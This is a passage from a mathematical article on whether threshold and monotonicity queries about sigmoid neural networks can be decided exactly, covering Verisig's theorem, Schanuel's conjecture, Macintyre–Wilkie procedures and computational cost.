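On the unit square, the upper bound on X₁ is e instead of 2, so the theorem does not apply. The only rational value the assumption allows for a bias or bound is 0. *Verisig* claims in its abstract that decidability holds for all networks with one hidden layer, and mentions no such restriction there.

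The theorem does not even cover the small network that *Verisig* uses as an illustration elsewhere in the paper. This network has the output

3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2),

with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Its biases and bounds are ordinary decimal numbers, and none of them is 0.

The theorem in *Verisig* differs slightly between the 2018 preprint and the 2019 conference paper. The preprint requires only the hidden layer's weights to be rational. This allows biases such as ln 2, but it puts no condition on W₂ and b₂, which must also be rational (or at least algebraic) for the proof to work. The conference paper requires all the network's parameters to be rational and each bias in the hidden layer to be the logarithm of a rational number. Only a bias of 0 meets both conditions. The input bounds are not parameters of the network, so an input interval from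 0 to ln 2 is still possible.

Both versions suggest changing the weights slightly to satisfy the assumption, although the numbers that need to change are the biases and the input bounds. Even a small change can alter the answer. Suppose we ask whether f can reach 1.4621 on the unit square, and replace the upper bound of 1 with ln 2.718 ≈ 0.9999. Then X₁ can be at most 2.718, but reaching the threshold requires X₁ to be at least 1.4621/0.5379 ≈ 2.71816, so the answer is no. On the unit square X₁ can be as large as e ≈ 2.71828, so the correct answer is yes.

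*Verisig* also argues that a single hidden layer is not too restrictive, because such networks can approximate any continuous function. But if we replace a deeper network with an approximation that has one hidden layer, an exact answer about the approximation is again only an approximate answer about the original. The controllers in the paper's two case studies, a car and a quadrotor, both have two hidden layers, so the theorem covers neither.

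### Keeping e as a symbol

We do not need to change any constants, because Tarski's method can work without knowing their values. For f on the unit square, write t for e. The new variables X₁ and X₂ then range from 1 to t, and the polynomial inequality stays the same. The argument that gave 2 ≥ τ/(2 − τ) for the smaller square now gives

t ≥ τ/(2 − τ).

Having eliminated the inputs, we use the value of t for the first time. For τ = 1.46, the right-hand side is 73/27 ≈ 2.704, which is smaller than e, so f can reach 1.46. For τ = 1.47, it is 147/53 ≈ 2.774, which is larger than e, so f cannot reach 1.47. The maximum of f, reached at the input (1, 0), is 2e/(1 + e) ≈ 1.4621, the same irrational number as for the first example network.

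The same steps work for every unmixed query about a network with one hidden layer if the weights are rational and the biases and bounds are rational or log-rational. We write the query as a formula of real arithmetic in the variables X_j = e^(x_j/D), the neurons' outputs and t = e^(1/M).

We then eliminate every variable except t. This leaves conditions such as p(t) > 0 and p(t) = 0, joined by "and" and "or", where each p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. We find the sign of each p(t) as in the one-input case, which determines whether the combined condition is true.

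Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti use this method for a problem about stochastic games. Their formula has one real variable for each state of the game and contains rational powers of a constant such as 1/e. They find a common denominator d of the exponents and introduce a variable x with x^d equal to the constant, which makes all the exponents whole numbers. They then eliminate x and the state variables. For a network, the same substitution would let us evaluate the final polynomials at e itself, whatever M is.

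The application to sigmoid networks follows from an elementary derivation, not taken from a published proof. It shows that the claim in Verisig's abstract is correct for networks with rational weights and biases on boxes with rational bounds, although the printed theorem does not prove it.

### A tie along a whole edge

The lowest output of f on the unit square is a tie at many inputs at once. If we set τ = 1 in the polynomial inequality, the term with X₂ disappears, leaving

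X₁² − 1 ≥ 0.

The output is therefore at least 1 exactly when x₁ ≥ 0, whatever x₂ is. Its minimum on the square is 1, which it takes at every point of the edge x₁ = 0. The answer to "Can the output be less than 1?" is therefore no, but changing "less than 1" to "1 or less" changes the answer to yes.

Subdividing the square does not settle the first of these questions if we only compute approximate bounds on each piece. Pieces that touch the edge contain inputs where the output is exactly 1, so a lower bound with any error falls below 1. Smaller pieces reduce the error, but some pieces always touch the edge. The exact calculation settles the question by reducing it to whether X₁² can be less than 1 when X₁ is between 1 and t, which is impossible.

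Monotonicity gives another example. To test whether the output ever rises with x₂, we can look at the slope, as with one input. For f, the slope in the direction of x₂ is

h₁(1 − h₁) − h₂(1 − h₂).

For a neuron with pre-activation z, we have h(1 − h) = 1/(e^z + e^(−z) + 2). The first term of the slope is therefore larger than the second exactly when

X₁X₂ + 1/(X₁X₂) < X₁/X₂ + X₂/X₁.

The left side minus the right side equals (X₁ − 1/X₁)(X₂ − 1/X₂). Neither factor is negative on the unit square, so the slope is never positive and the output never rises with x₂. The slope is zero on the edges x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 and negative elsewhere.

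### Fractional weights and biases

In the illustrative network from *Verisig*, the decimal weights in the hidden layer have denominators 10, 5, 10 and 2. Their least common denominator is 10, so D = 10, and the exponents are 3 and 2 for the first neuron and 1 and 5 for the second. Using the product of the denominators, 10·5·10·2 = 1000, would give exponents of 300 and 200 for the first neuron and 100 and 500 for the second.

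We can take M = 10 as well, so that t = e^(1/10). The two biases contribute t and t², X₁ ranges from t² to t³, and X₂ ranges from t to t². The neurons are

h₁ = tX₁³X₂²/(1 + tX₁³X₂²) and h₂ = t²X₁X₂⁵/(1 + t²X₁X₂⁵).

Can the output 3h₁ + 5h₂ reach 6.5? Both neurons rise with X₁ and X₂, so we can eliminate the two variables by giving them their largest values, t³ and t². The first neuron then becomes t¹⁴/(1 + t¹⁴) and the second t¹⁵/(1 + t¹⁵). After clearing the denominators, the condition is

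3t²⁹ − 3t¹⁵ − 7t¹⁴ − 13 ≥ 0.

At t = e^(1/10), the left side is about −0.309, so the answer is no. The maximum output is about 6.4944.

This elimination was easy because all the weights are positive. If a network's weights have different signs, its maximum may lie inside the box or partway along one of the box's edges. Finding it then generally requires a full quantifier elimination, and the computation this takes grows quickly with the number of inputs and neurons.

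### Other input regions

*Verisig* suggests that the restriction to intervals might be relaxed. The same substitution does handle any linear inequality or equation with rational coefficients. For example, if two inputs are shares of a whole, the condition x₁ + x₂ = 1 becomes X₁X₂ = e^(1/D).

Suppose we restrict f to the triangle 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. The new condition is simply X₁ ≤ X₂. The output still falls as X₂ rises, so the best choice is now X₂ = X₁. Substituting this into the polynomial inequality gives

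(3 − 2τ)X₁² ≥ 2τ − 1.

For τ between 1 and 3/2, the network can therefore reach τ if and only if t² ≥ (2τ − 1)/(3 − 2τ), where t is again e. For τ = 1.38, the right-hand side is about 7.33, which is less than e² ≈ 7.39, so the network can reach 1.38. For τ = 1.39, it is about 8.09, so the network cannot reach 1.39. The maximum on the triangle is σ(2) + 1/2 ≈ 1.3808.

A disc would make the query mixed, and for mixed queries with several directions we have only conditional procedures in general.

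### Algebraic biases

Biases and input bounds can also be irrational algebraic numbers, but then a single t may not be enough. We need numbers β₁, …, β_r that are linearly independent over the rationals, such that every constant exponent is a sum of integer multiples of them. For example, if the exponents are 1/2, √2 and 1 + √2/3, we can take β₁ = 1/2 and β₂ = √2/3. Once we have written all the exponents in terms of one algebraic number, we can find such numbers using only linear algebra.

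We then set t_i = e^(β_i), keep t₁, …, t_r as free variables during the elimination, and obtain conditions on polynomials in the constants e^(β₁), …, e^(β_r). By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, these constants satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients, so we can recognise zeros as before.

For example, add a bias of √2 to the first neuron of f:

σ(x₁ + x₂ + √2) + σ(x₁ − x₂).

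This is f with 1/√2 added to both inputs. On the unit square its output therefore also rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, and its maximum is σ(1 + √2) + σ(1). With t₁ = e and t₂ = e^√2, the network can reach a rational threshold τ between 1 and 2 exactly when

(2 − τ)t₁²t₂ − (τ − 1)(t₁t₂ + t₁) − τ ≥ 0.

The coefficients are never all zero, so there is no tie. For τ = 1.65 the left side is about −0.047, and the answer is no. The maximum is about 1.6490.

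In *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, Kojelis and Lutz (2026) study similar numbers in graph neural networks, which compute a value for each node of a graph from the values of its neighbours. They define the field of all fractions P(e^(1/κ))/Q(e^(1/κ)), where P and Q are polynomials with rational coefficients and κ is a positive whole number. The output of a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and rational weights and biases belongs to such a field at every rational input. Their main theorem covers networks with any fixed number of layers and assumes Schanuel's conjecture.

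Irrational weights in the hidden layer are harder to handle than irrational biases. The neurons σ(x₁) and σ(√2·x₁) contain X₁ and X₁ raised to the power √2, and no polynomial equation connects them. An exception is an irrational factor that all the weights on one input share. For example, the neurons σ(√2·x₁ + x₂) and σ(3√2·x₁ − x₂) have whole-number weights if we treat √2·x₁ as the input. The bounds on this new input are algebraic, so the method applies.

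### Using a solver that accepts only rational constants

Many programs for real arithmetic do not accept a constant such as e^(1/M). Replacing each exponential constant with a nearby fraction is risky, particularly at a tie. Take the network

g(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂ + 1/2) + σ(x₁ − x₂ − 1/2)

on the unit square. The sum of two sigmoids is less than 1 exactly when the sum of their pre-activations is negative. Here that sum is 2x₁, so the output never falls below 1. Now replace e^(1/2) ≈ 1.6487 with 33/20 and e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.6065 with 3/5. The biases change to about 0.5008 and −0.5108, and their sum is ln(99/100) instead of 0. On the edge x₁ = 0, the output of the changed network is below 1. More accurate fractions give the same wrong answer whenever their product is less than 1.

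The two biases stay balanced if we choose one fraction r for t = e^(1/2) and use 1/r for e^(−1/2) and r² for the input bound e. More generally, replacing t with a fraction throughout a formula gives the same answer if the fraction is close enough to t. After the elimination, a polynomial whose coefficients are all zero is zero for any value of t. Every other polynomial is nonzero at the true value of t, so it keeps its sign in some interval around that value.

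We can turn this into a procedure that needs only rational constants. We choose two fractions r₁ and r₂ with r₁ < e^(1/M) < r₂ and make t an ordinary variable between them. We then use a complete solver for real arithmetic to check whether the answer to the query is yes for every such t, and whether it is no for every such t. If either holds, that is the answer to the original query. Otherwise, we choose fractions closer to e^(1/M) and repeat. The procedure always stops, because the answer can change only at roots of finitely many nonzero polynomials with integer coefficients, and e^(1/M) is transcendental, so it is not one of those roots. This argument is elementary and does not come from a published source.

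For f and the threshold 1.46, the fractions 2.718 and 2.719 are close enough to settle the query on the first attempt, because the answer is yes for every t of at least 73/27 ≈ 2.704. They are not close enough for the threshold 1.4621, because the answer changes between them, at about 2.71816. Replacing 2.718 with 2.7182 settles that query.

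## Queries for which only conditional procedures are known

Replacing the unit square with the unit disc can put a network with one hidden layer beyond the unconditional procedures. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 2σ(x₁) + σ(x₂)

on the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and ask whether f can reach a rational threshold τ. The disc makes this query mixed, so no substitution removes all the exponentials.

### A maximum with no algebraic coordinate

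The output rises with both inputs, so its maximum lies on the circle, at a point where both coordinates are positive. At that point, a small step along the circle does not change the output to first order. This gives two conditions:

x₁² + x₂² = 1 and 2x₂·σ′(x₁) = x₁·σ′(x₂).

Write A = e^(x₁) and B = e^(x₂). Since σ′(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z)², the second condition is

2x₂A(1 + B)² = x₁B(1 + A)².

Only one point with positive coordinates satisfies both conditions, at about (0.870, 0.492), and the output there is about 2.0303. The answer is therefore yes for τ = 2.03, as the point (0.87, 0.493) proves, and no for τ = 2.031. A few digits of the output settle both queries, but to prove that the comparison stops for every rational τ, we have to rule out a tie between τ and the exact output.

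Neither coordinate of the maximum is algebraic, so Lindemann–Weierstrass does not help here. Suppose that x₂/x₁ is a rational number q. Then x₁ = 1/√(1 + q²) is algebraic, and A and B are powers of a single transcendental number, so the equation 2q·σ′(x₁) = σ′(q·x₁) would have to hold with any real number s in place of x₁. Taking s = 0 gives q = 1/2, but σ′(s) and σ′(s/2) differ for every nonzero s. So x₂/x₁ is irrational. If one coordinate were algebraic, the other would be too, and A and B would be algebraically independent, which contradicts the second condition.

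Schanuel's conjecture does rule out the tie. If f equalled τ at the maximum, we would have a third equation,

2A/(1 + A) + B/(1 + B) = τ.

This determines B from A. The second condition then gives x₂/x₁, and the circle gives x₁ and x₂. All four numbers would depend algebraically on A, so no two of them would be algebraically independent. But x₁ and x₂ are linearly independent over the rationals, so by the conjecture at least two of the four must be algebraically independent. This argument is elementary and does not come from a published source.

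Some mixed queries of this kind need no conjecture. For σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) on the same disc, the maximum is at x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2 by symmetry. Its value, 2σ(1/√2) ≈ 1.3395, cannot equal any rational threshold, by Lindemann's theorem. The optimality conditions are therefore worth working out before giving up on an unconditional answer.

### Exponentials inside exponents

With a second layer of sigmoids, the difficulty can appear at a single rational input. Suppose a classifier outputs σ(3σ(x)) for x ≤ 1. Its output reaches a threshold γ exactly when 3σ(x) ≥ ln(γ/(1 − γ)). The largest value of 3σ(x) is 3e/(1 + e) ≈ 2.1932, at x = 1. For γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is ln 9 ≈ 2.1972, so the classifier never reaches 0.9.

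For a general rational γ, put q = γ/(1 − γ). A tie would mean that

3e/(1 + e) = ln q, or e = ln q/(3 − ln q).

The transcendence of e, and of ln q for q ≠ 1, does not rule out this relation, and Baker's theorem does not apply because it requires algebraic coefficients. No published theorem seems to exclude the relation for every q. Schanuel's conjecture does, because 1 and ln q are linearly independent over the rationals when q ≠ 1. The conjecture then implies that two of the numbers 1, ln q, e and q are algebraically independent, and these must be e and ln q because 1 and q are rational.

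For an example with two full hidden layers, let

h = σ(x), y = σ(h) + σ(h + 1),

and set x = 1. Then h is s = e/(1 + e), and y ≈ 1.5246. With u = e^s, the equation y = c becomes

(2 − c)e·u² + (1 − c)(1 + e)u − c = 0.

To show that y never equals a rational c, we need to know that e and e^(e/(1+e)) satisfy no equation of this form. The conjecture implies this in the same way as for σ(σ(1)), but again no published proof seems to cover it. For each network and input, the only possible bad threshold is the output itself, if it is rational, but nobody can rule that out in advance.

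Such facts look modest, but Jones and Servi describe even some simple cases of Schanuel's conjecture as major problems.

Closed loops lead to the same kind of number. In the earlier control example with two tanh neurons, a state that starts at 1 and is not disturbed moves to about 0.7686 and then to about 0.5329. Lindemann's theorem handles the first value, which is a ratio of polynomials in e², but the second value contains e raised to a multiple of the first.

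### How the conditional procedure works

Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure covers all these queries. It first reduces a query to whether a single exponential polynomial has a real root. As Karimov and colleagues explain, a strict inequality F < 0 becomes the equation F + e^t = 0 with a new variable t, and several equations can be combined into one because a sum of squares of expressions is zero exactly when each expression is zero.

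To confirm that a root exists, the procedure searches for one that it can isolate. If any root exists, at least one is also a nonsingular solution of a system with as many equations as unknowns, meaning that the determinant of the system's matrix of first derivatives is not zero there. Such a solution has no others nearby, and Newton's method finds it to any precision from a good enough starting point. The procedure tries all such systems and starting points in turn.

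For the disc, the two optimality conditions form such a system. It remains to determine whether

g = 2A(1 + B) + B(1 + A) − τ(1 + A)(1 + B)

is positive, negative or zero at the maximum. Newton's method only gives approximations to g, so the procedure needs a computable gap to recognise a zero. Schanuel's conjecture guarantees that the procedure can find one.

Karimov and colleagues describe a test for whether a particular number is zero, which shows why the conjecture helps. The test applies to expressions built from rational numbers with arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms, and it runs two searches in parallel. One computes more and more digits to try to show that the expression is not zero. The other looks for an algebraic proof that it is zero, starting with whole-number relations among the exponents.

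The following network with two hidden layers produces a tie:

h₁ = σ(x), h₂ = σ(−x), y = σ(2h₁ − 1) + σ(2h₂ − 1).

At x = 1, the digits of y − 1 are all zeros. The second search tries small whole numbers and finds that the two exponents, 2h₁ − 1 and 2h₂ − 1, seem to sum to 0. Substituting e/(1 + e) for h₁ and 1/(1 + e) for h₂ proves that they do. One exponential is therefore the reciprocal of the other, and replacing it with that reciprocal makes everything in y − 1 cancel. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, every tie between such expressions has a proof of this kind, so one of the two searches always succeeds.

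The search for roots can only confirm a yes. To confirm a no, Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure lists the consequences of a suitable set of axioms together with the existence statements it has already confirmed. Berarducci and Gallinaro show that, under the conjecture, simpler axioms alone are enough. These axioms are the rules for an ordered field, a least upper bound for every nonempty bounded set that a formula defines, exp(0) = 1, and the statement that exp is its own derivative. One can then decide a statement by listing all proofs from these axioms until either it or its negation appears, though this is not practical.

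### Running the procedure without assuming the conjecture

The axioms are true whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is, so only termination depends on the conjecture. If the procedure ran forever on some query, the conjecture would be false, but we could not learn this by waiting, because we could not tell an endless run from a very long one.

Some algorithms that rely on the conjecture could return wrong answers if it is false. Karimov and colleagues mention one such procedure, for statements about integers and the sine function. It is therefore worth checking whether a conditional method needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it stops or also to guarantee that its answers are correct.

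When the input region is a box or a disc and the query has a single threshold, two simple programs together settle the query unless the maximum output equals the threshold. Only that case requires the more elaborate procedure. The first program tests more and more rational inputs, looking for an output above the threshold. The second divides the region into ever smaller pieces and computes an upper bound on the output for each piece. If every bound is below the threshold, the answer is no.

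Controlled physical systems often involve sines and cosines too, such as the cosine in *Verisig*'s car example. According to Karimov and colleagues, Macintyre and Wilkie extended their result to sine and cosine on bounded intervals in unpublished work. Chonev and colleagues state that this extension assumes Schanuel's conjecture for complex numbers. The extension covers the car example for any fixed number of steps, because the car's position then stays within known bounds. With sine on the whole real line, the theory is undecidable, because a formula can then define the integers.

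Allowing an unlimited number of steps adds an obstacle besides the exponential function. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, feed the output of a ReLU network back into it as the next input. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether some starting point in a given box ever reaches another box, even if each hidden layer has at most four neurons. Schanuel's conjecture would not help here, because ReLU networks with rational weights contain no exponentials.

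### Why Tarski's problem is equivalent

Isac and colleagues proved the equivalence for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations. One direction is easy because a query is already a formula with exponentials. For the other direction, they have to turn any statement about real numbers and exponentials into a query.

Their queries allow only linear conditions, so the activations must supply products. NLReLU, which is ln(max(z, 0) + 1), provides the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1), and for x between 0 and 1,

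ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

For positive numbers, c = ab can be written as ln c = ln a + ln b. Isac and colleagues also have to remove "for all" quantifiers, because a query contains only "there exists". Wilkie's theorem guarantees that a suitable formula exists, but no one knows how to compute it for e^x. They therefore use the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), for which Macintyre and Wilkie showed how to compute the formula. A decision procedure for real arithmetic with this function would also give one for e^x.

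Few networks use NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues name removing it as a goal. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* still includes it in 2026, and there seems to be no published version without it. The following argument does not use NLReLU. It is elementary apart from its use of Macintyre and Wilkie's theorems, and it does not come from a published source.

Berarducci and Gallinaro explain that an algorithm that decides whether an exponential polynomial p(x₁, …, xₙ, e^(x₁), …, e^(xₙ)) has a real root would solve Tarski's problem. If the conditions in a query may be polynomial, this root question can be written as a mixed query about a network with one hidden layer. The network has one neuron h_i = σ(x_i) for each variable, with every weight equal to 1 and every bias equal to 0. Replacing e^(x_i) with h_i/(1 − h_i) and clearing the denominators turns the root equation into a polynomial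 condition on the inputs and neurons.

If the conditions must be linear, the sigmoid can supply the products itself:

1. **Reciprocals.** For u between 0 and 1, choose p with σ(p) = u and c with σ(c) = 2/3, so that c = ln 2. Then w = σ(p + c) equals 2u/(1 + u), and 1/(1 + u) = 1 − w/2. This gives the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 2.
2. **Squares.** For z between 1 and 3/2, use 1/z − 1/(z + 1) = 1/(z² + z). Taking the reciprocal of this difference gives z² + z, and subtracting z gives z². Multiplying by constants brings every number whose reciprocal we need into the range from 1 to 2.
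3. **Products.** Shifting and rescaling gives the square of any number between −1 and 1. The product of two such numbers is ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)².
4. **Large numbers.** Write each real x as a/b, with a between −1 and 1 and b positive and at most 1, and multiply out the denominators. The exponent in exp(1/(1 + x²)) becomes w = b²/(a² + b²), which is at most 1, and e^w = 1/(1 − σ(w)) − 1.

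Every "there exists" statement with the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) becomes a query about one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. An unconditional procedure for all mixed queries about networks with one hidden layer would therefore solve Tarski's problem.

The same is true of unmixed queries about networks with two hidden layers, if the conditions may be polynomial and may involve hidden neurons. The first layer's outputs then serve as the bounded numbers a, b and w, and the second layer supplies the exponentials. These results concern whole classes of queries, so a particular small query may still be easy.

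### Training a sigmoid network

Training, unlike verification, treats the weights as unknowns. They multiply the values of neurons, so products of unknowns arise without any special construction. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2024) studies the exact version of the training problem, which asks whether some choice of real weights and biases lets a network with a given layout meet a given error threshold on given training data.

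Deciding whether a network with sigmoid and identity activations can fit its training examples with zero error is provably equivalent to deciding "there exists" statements about real numbers and exponentials. The problem is therefore equivalent to Tarski's problem even without NLReLU activations. The proof breaks such a statement into equations of the forms x = 1, x + y + z = 0, xy = −1 and x + σ(y) = 0. Each variable becomes a trainable weight, and if the network fits three training examples with zero error, its weights satisfy all the equations.

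The construction fixes some weights at 1 and all biases at 0. Hankala and colleagues leave open whether the result also holds for fully connected networks in which training can change every weight and bias.

The problem is easier if the error must be strictly below the threshold. If suitable weights exist, suitable rational weights also exist, because a small enough change to the weights keeps the error below the threshold. A program that tries all rational weights will eventually find suitable ones if they exist, but otherwise it runs forever.

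### One input with irrational weights

Irrational weights can leave even an unmixed one-input query with only a conditional procedure, though two weights such as 1 and √2 can still be handled unconditionally. Suppose a network contains the neurons σ(x) and σ(√2·x), with no biases, and let X = e^x and Y = e^(√2·x). Where the output touches a rational threshold inside the interval without crossing it, the output equals the threshold and its slope is zero.

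This gives two polynomial equations in X and Y. After we remove repeated factors, they have only finitely many common solutions, all algebraic. But Y is X raised to the power √2, and by the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, an algebraic number other than 0 and 1 raised to an irrational algebraic power is transcendental. The only possible touching point is therefore x = 0, which we can check directly. This argument is elementary and does not come from a published source.

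The argument fails if we add σ(√3·x), because there are then three exponentials but still only two equations. Schanuel's conjecture would exclude a touching point at any x other than 0. For such x, the numbers x, √2·x and √3·x are linearly independent over the rationals, so the conjecture implies that at least three of these numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent. The exponents are algebraic multiples of one another, so at most one of the three can be an exponent. At least two of the exponentials must therefore be algebraically independent, but the two equations allow only one.

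Chonev and colleagues prove that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, it is decidable whether a function of the form P₁(x)e^(λ₁x) + … + P_m(x)e^(λ_m·x) has a root in a bounded interval. The coefficients of the polynomials and the λ's are algebraic, and the λ's can be complex, so the function can oscillate. Chonev and colleagues describe decidability without the conjecture as an open problem.

The main difficulty is a local minimum that seems to touch zero. The procedure first splits the function into factors for which the conjecture rules out repeated real roots. It then covers the interval with discs in the complex plane and counts the roots in each with a contour integral. Non-real roots come in mirror-image pairs, so an odd count proves there is a real root. If every count is zero, there is none. Otherwise the procedure tries smaller discs until it can separate the real roots from the others.

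## How fast the exact computation grows

The amount of computation needed for an exact answer about a network with one hidden layer depends on how many neurons and inputs it has and on the denominators of its weights. We can work out all the relevant sizes before starting. The denominators often matter most, although we can learn little from them about what the network does.

### Terms and degree for one input

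For a one-input network with N neurons and positive weights w_i = k_i/D, we turn a threshold query into a polynomial in X = e^(x/D) by multiplying by N factors of the form 1 + B_i·X^(k_i). Each term of the expanded product takes either 1 or B_i·X^(k_i) from each factor, so at most 2^N different powers of X occur. The highest exponent is the sum of the k_i, which is D times the sum of the weights.

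For the weights 1.25, −0.5 and 2, D is 4 and the k_i are 5, 2 and 8 (a negative weight counts by its absolute value). The exponents are 0, 2, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13 and 15. Small changes to the weights can have a large effect on the degree:

| Weights | D | Degree | Terms at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25, −0.5, 2 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 1.253, −0.517, 2.041 | 1000 | 3811 | 8 |
| The same three as 32-bit floating-point numbers | 16,777,216 | about 64 million | 8 |
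| Twenty weights equal to 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Twenty neurons with unrelated weights can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 terms. The last row has only 21 because a polynomial of degree d has at most d + 1 terms.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so a weight between 1/2 and 1 is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, and one between 1/16 and 1/8 is a multiple of 2⁻²⁷. The smallest weight usually determines D, and a single weight near 0.001 can make D as large as 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. The example two-neuron network from *Verisig* has degree 11 with its decimal weights, but about 148 million when they are stored in this format.

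If all the k_i share a factor, we can remove it by rescaling the input. For example, the weights 0.3 and 0.6 become 1 and 2 if we treat 0.3x as the input. So if a network stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127 times a common scale, its degree is at most 127N, whatever the scale is.

Biases do not change the degree in X, but biases with larger denominators give the coefficients a higher degree in t = e^(1/M).

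### Dense and sparse methods

Can the network σ(1.253x) − σ(0.517x) exceed 0.19? With D = 1000, the condition is

−19 − 119X⁵¹⁷ + 81X¹²⁵³ − 19X¹⁷⁷⁰ > 0.

The polynomial has four terms, but the remainders in its Sturm sequence are usually dense, meaning that they contain most powers of X. If the degree falls by one at each division, the sequence contains about 1.57 million coefficients, which grow longer as the sequence proceeds. With 32-bit weights, it would contain several hundred trillion coefficients.

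A sparse method works only with the terms that occur. It can use the pseudo-derivatives from "One-input queries in which the input itself appears". When x appears only in exponents, each pseudo-derivative has one term fewer than the one before it.

| Function | Terms | Real roots |
|---|---|---|
| −19 − 119e^(0.517x) + 81e^(1.253x) − 19e^(1.77x) | 4 | none |
| −61.523 + 101.493e^(0.736x) − 33.63e^(1.253x) | 3 | −0.197, 1.795 |
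| 74.699 − 42.138e^(0.517x) | 2 | 1.107 |

The last function changes from positive to negative at 1.107, so the second function rises until that point and then falls. The second function is about 33 at 1.107 and negative far to either side, so it has two roots, −0.197 and 1.795. The original function therefore falls until −0.197, rises until 1.795 and falls again. It is close to −19 far to the left and about −7.8 at 1.795, so it is never positive, and the network never exceeds 0.19.

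A function with m terms leads to a list with m(m + 1)/2 terms in total. That is 36 terms for three neurons, whatever D is, 524,800 for ten and about 550 billion for twenty. Sparse methods therefore suit networks with few neurons whose weights have large denominators. Dense methods suit networks with more neurons if the denominators are small. For instance, a network with 100 neurons and k_i of at most 16 has a degree of at most 1600.

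Sparse methods have more trouble with ties. A dense method recognises a repeated root by computing a greatest common divisor. To avoid that computation, we can use a gap for algebraic numbers that Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti quote. Let α be a root of an integer polynomial q, and let p be another integer polynomial. If p(α) is not zero, then

ln|p(α)| ≥ −deg(q)·(ln(deg(p) + 1) + ln H(p)) − deg(p)·(ln(deg(q) + 1) + ln H(q)),

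where H is the largest absolute value of a coefficient. In the example, this means that about 21,000 decimal places are enough to recognise a tie between the first two functions in the table. With 32-bit weights, the number is almost 700 million. The example did not need any of this precision, because −7.8 is far from zero.

*Trinomials and Deterministic Complexity Limits for Real Solving* (2022) gives a stronger result for polynomials with three terms. For all but a small fraction of them, its algorithm approximates every real root in time roughly proportional to the fourth power of log(dH), where d is the degree and H bounds the coefficients. Two neurons usually give four terms, but they give three if the threshold equals the value that the output approaches as x goes to −∞, because the constant term is then zero.

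The sparse count extends to mixed queries with one input. If the coefficients are polynomials in x of degree at most n, removing a term takes up to n + 1 differentiations, so m terms take at most m(n + 1) − 1 steps to reach a constant. Comparing a bias-free three-neuron network's output with its input takes at most 15 steps. For a linear exponent, *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* proves a bound of d(d + 1) steps, where d is the total degree. With the three-decimal weights above, d is 3812 and the bound is about 14.5 million. The smaller count is an elementary calculation, not taken from a published source.

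### Several inputs

With n inputs, the total degree can be as high as D times the sum of all the absolute weights in the hidden layer. The main cost is now quantifier elimination. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti quote the best known theoretical bound, which is due to Basu, Pollack and Roy. Suppose a formula has m polynomial conditions of degree at most d, and we want to eliminate n variables that all stand under "there exists", leaving only t. The time is then at most

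(md + 1)^(O(n)),

multiplied by a power of the formula's length. The notation O(n) stands for at most a constant times n.

We can write the same query in two ways. If we keep one variable h_i for each neuron, the formula stays short but has n + N variables. If we clear the denominators, only the n input variables remain, but the polynomial can have 2^N terms or more. Each extra neuron multiplies the bound by a power of md in the first form and roughly doubles the length of the formula in the second. Since md is usually much larger than 2, clearing the denominators takes less computation in theory when there are few inputs.

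The degree can grow much faster than the number of neurons. In a network with ten neurons, adding another of similar size raises the degree by about a tenth, but adding one decimal place to every weight raises it tenfold, which multiplies the elimination bound by up to 10^(O(n)).

We can avoid large exponents by repeated squaring, as Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti do in their proofs. Ten new variables for X², X⁴, …, X¹⁰²⁴ let us write X¹²⁵³ as the product X¹⁰²⁴·X¹²⁸·X⁶⁴·X³²·X⁴·X, which has degree 6. But the elimination now has ten more variables, which raises the exponent of the bound and offsets most of the gain from the smaller base.

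In practice, programs often use cylindrical algebraic decomposition. Davenport, Tonks and Uncu (2023) describe it as the first practical method for real quantifier elimination and still a major one, but the computation it requires grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. One reason is that eliminating one variable from two polynomials of total degree d can leave a polynomial of degree d², and this squaring can repeat at each step. Two eliminations can raise degree 15 to 50,625, and degree 3811 to about 2·10¹⁴.

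Davenport and colleagues say that virtual term substitution is more effective where it applies. It substitutes suitable expressions for one variable, which turns a problem in n variables into problems in n − 1 variables. The equation for a neuron's output is linear in h_i, so we can solve it for h_i and substitute the result. This has the same effect as clearing that neuron's denominator.

Worst-case results for quantifier elimination can make network queries look harder than they are. Chen and Moreno Maza (2015) note in *Quantifier Elimination by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition Based on Regular Chains* that the worst case is doubly exponential even if all the polynomials are linear and only one variable is free. This result is for general formulas, in which "for all" and "there exists" may alternate many times. In the Basu–Pollack–Roy bound, the sizes of the alternating blocks multiply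 in the exponent, so n blocks of one variable each give an exponent that is exponential in n. A threshold query has all n variables in a single block, so its exponent is only proportional to n.

### Published bounds

In the table, s is the number of polynomials in the formula, d bounds their degrees and H bounds their coefficients. An exponential-time algorithm takes at most 2^(p(L)) steps on an input of length L, where p is a polynomial. For triply exponential time, the limit is 2^(2^(2^(p(L)))).

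| Formulas | Bound | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "There exists x", with polynomials in x and one exponential of x | (2dH)^(O(s⁷d⁶)) | *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* |
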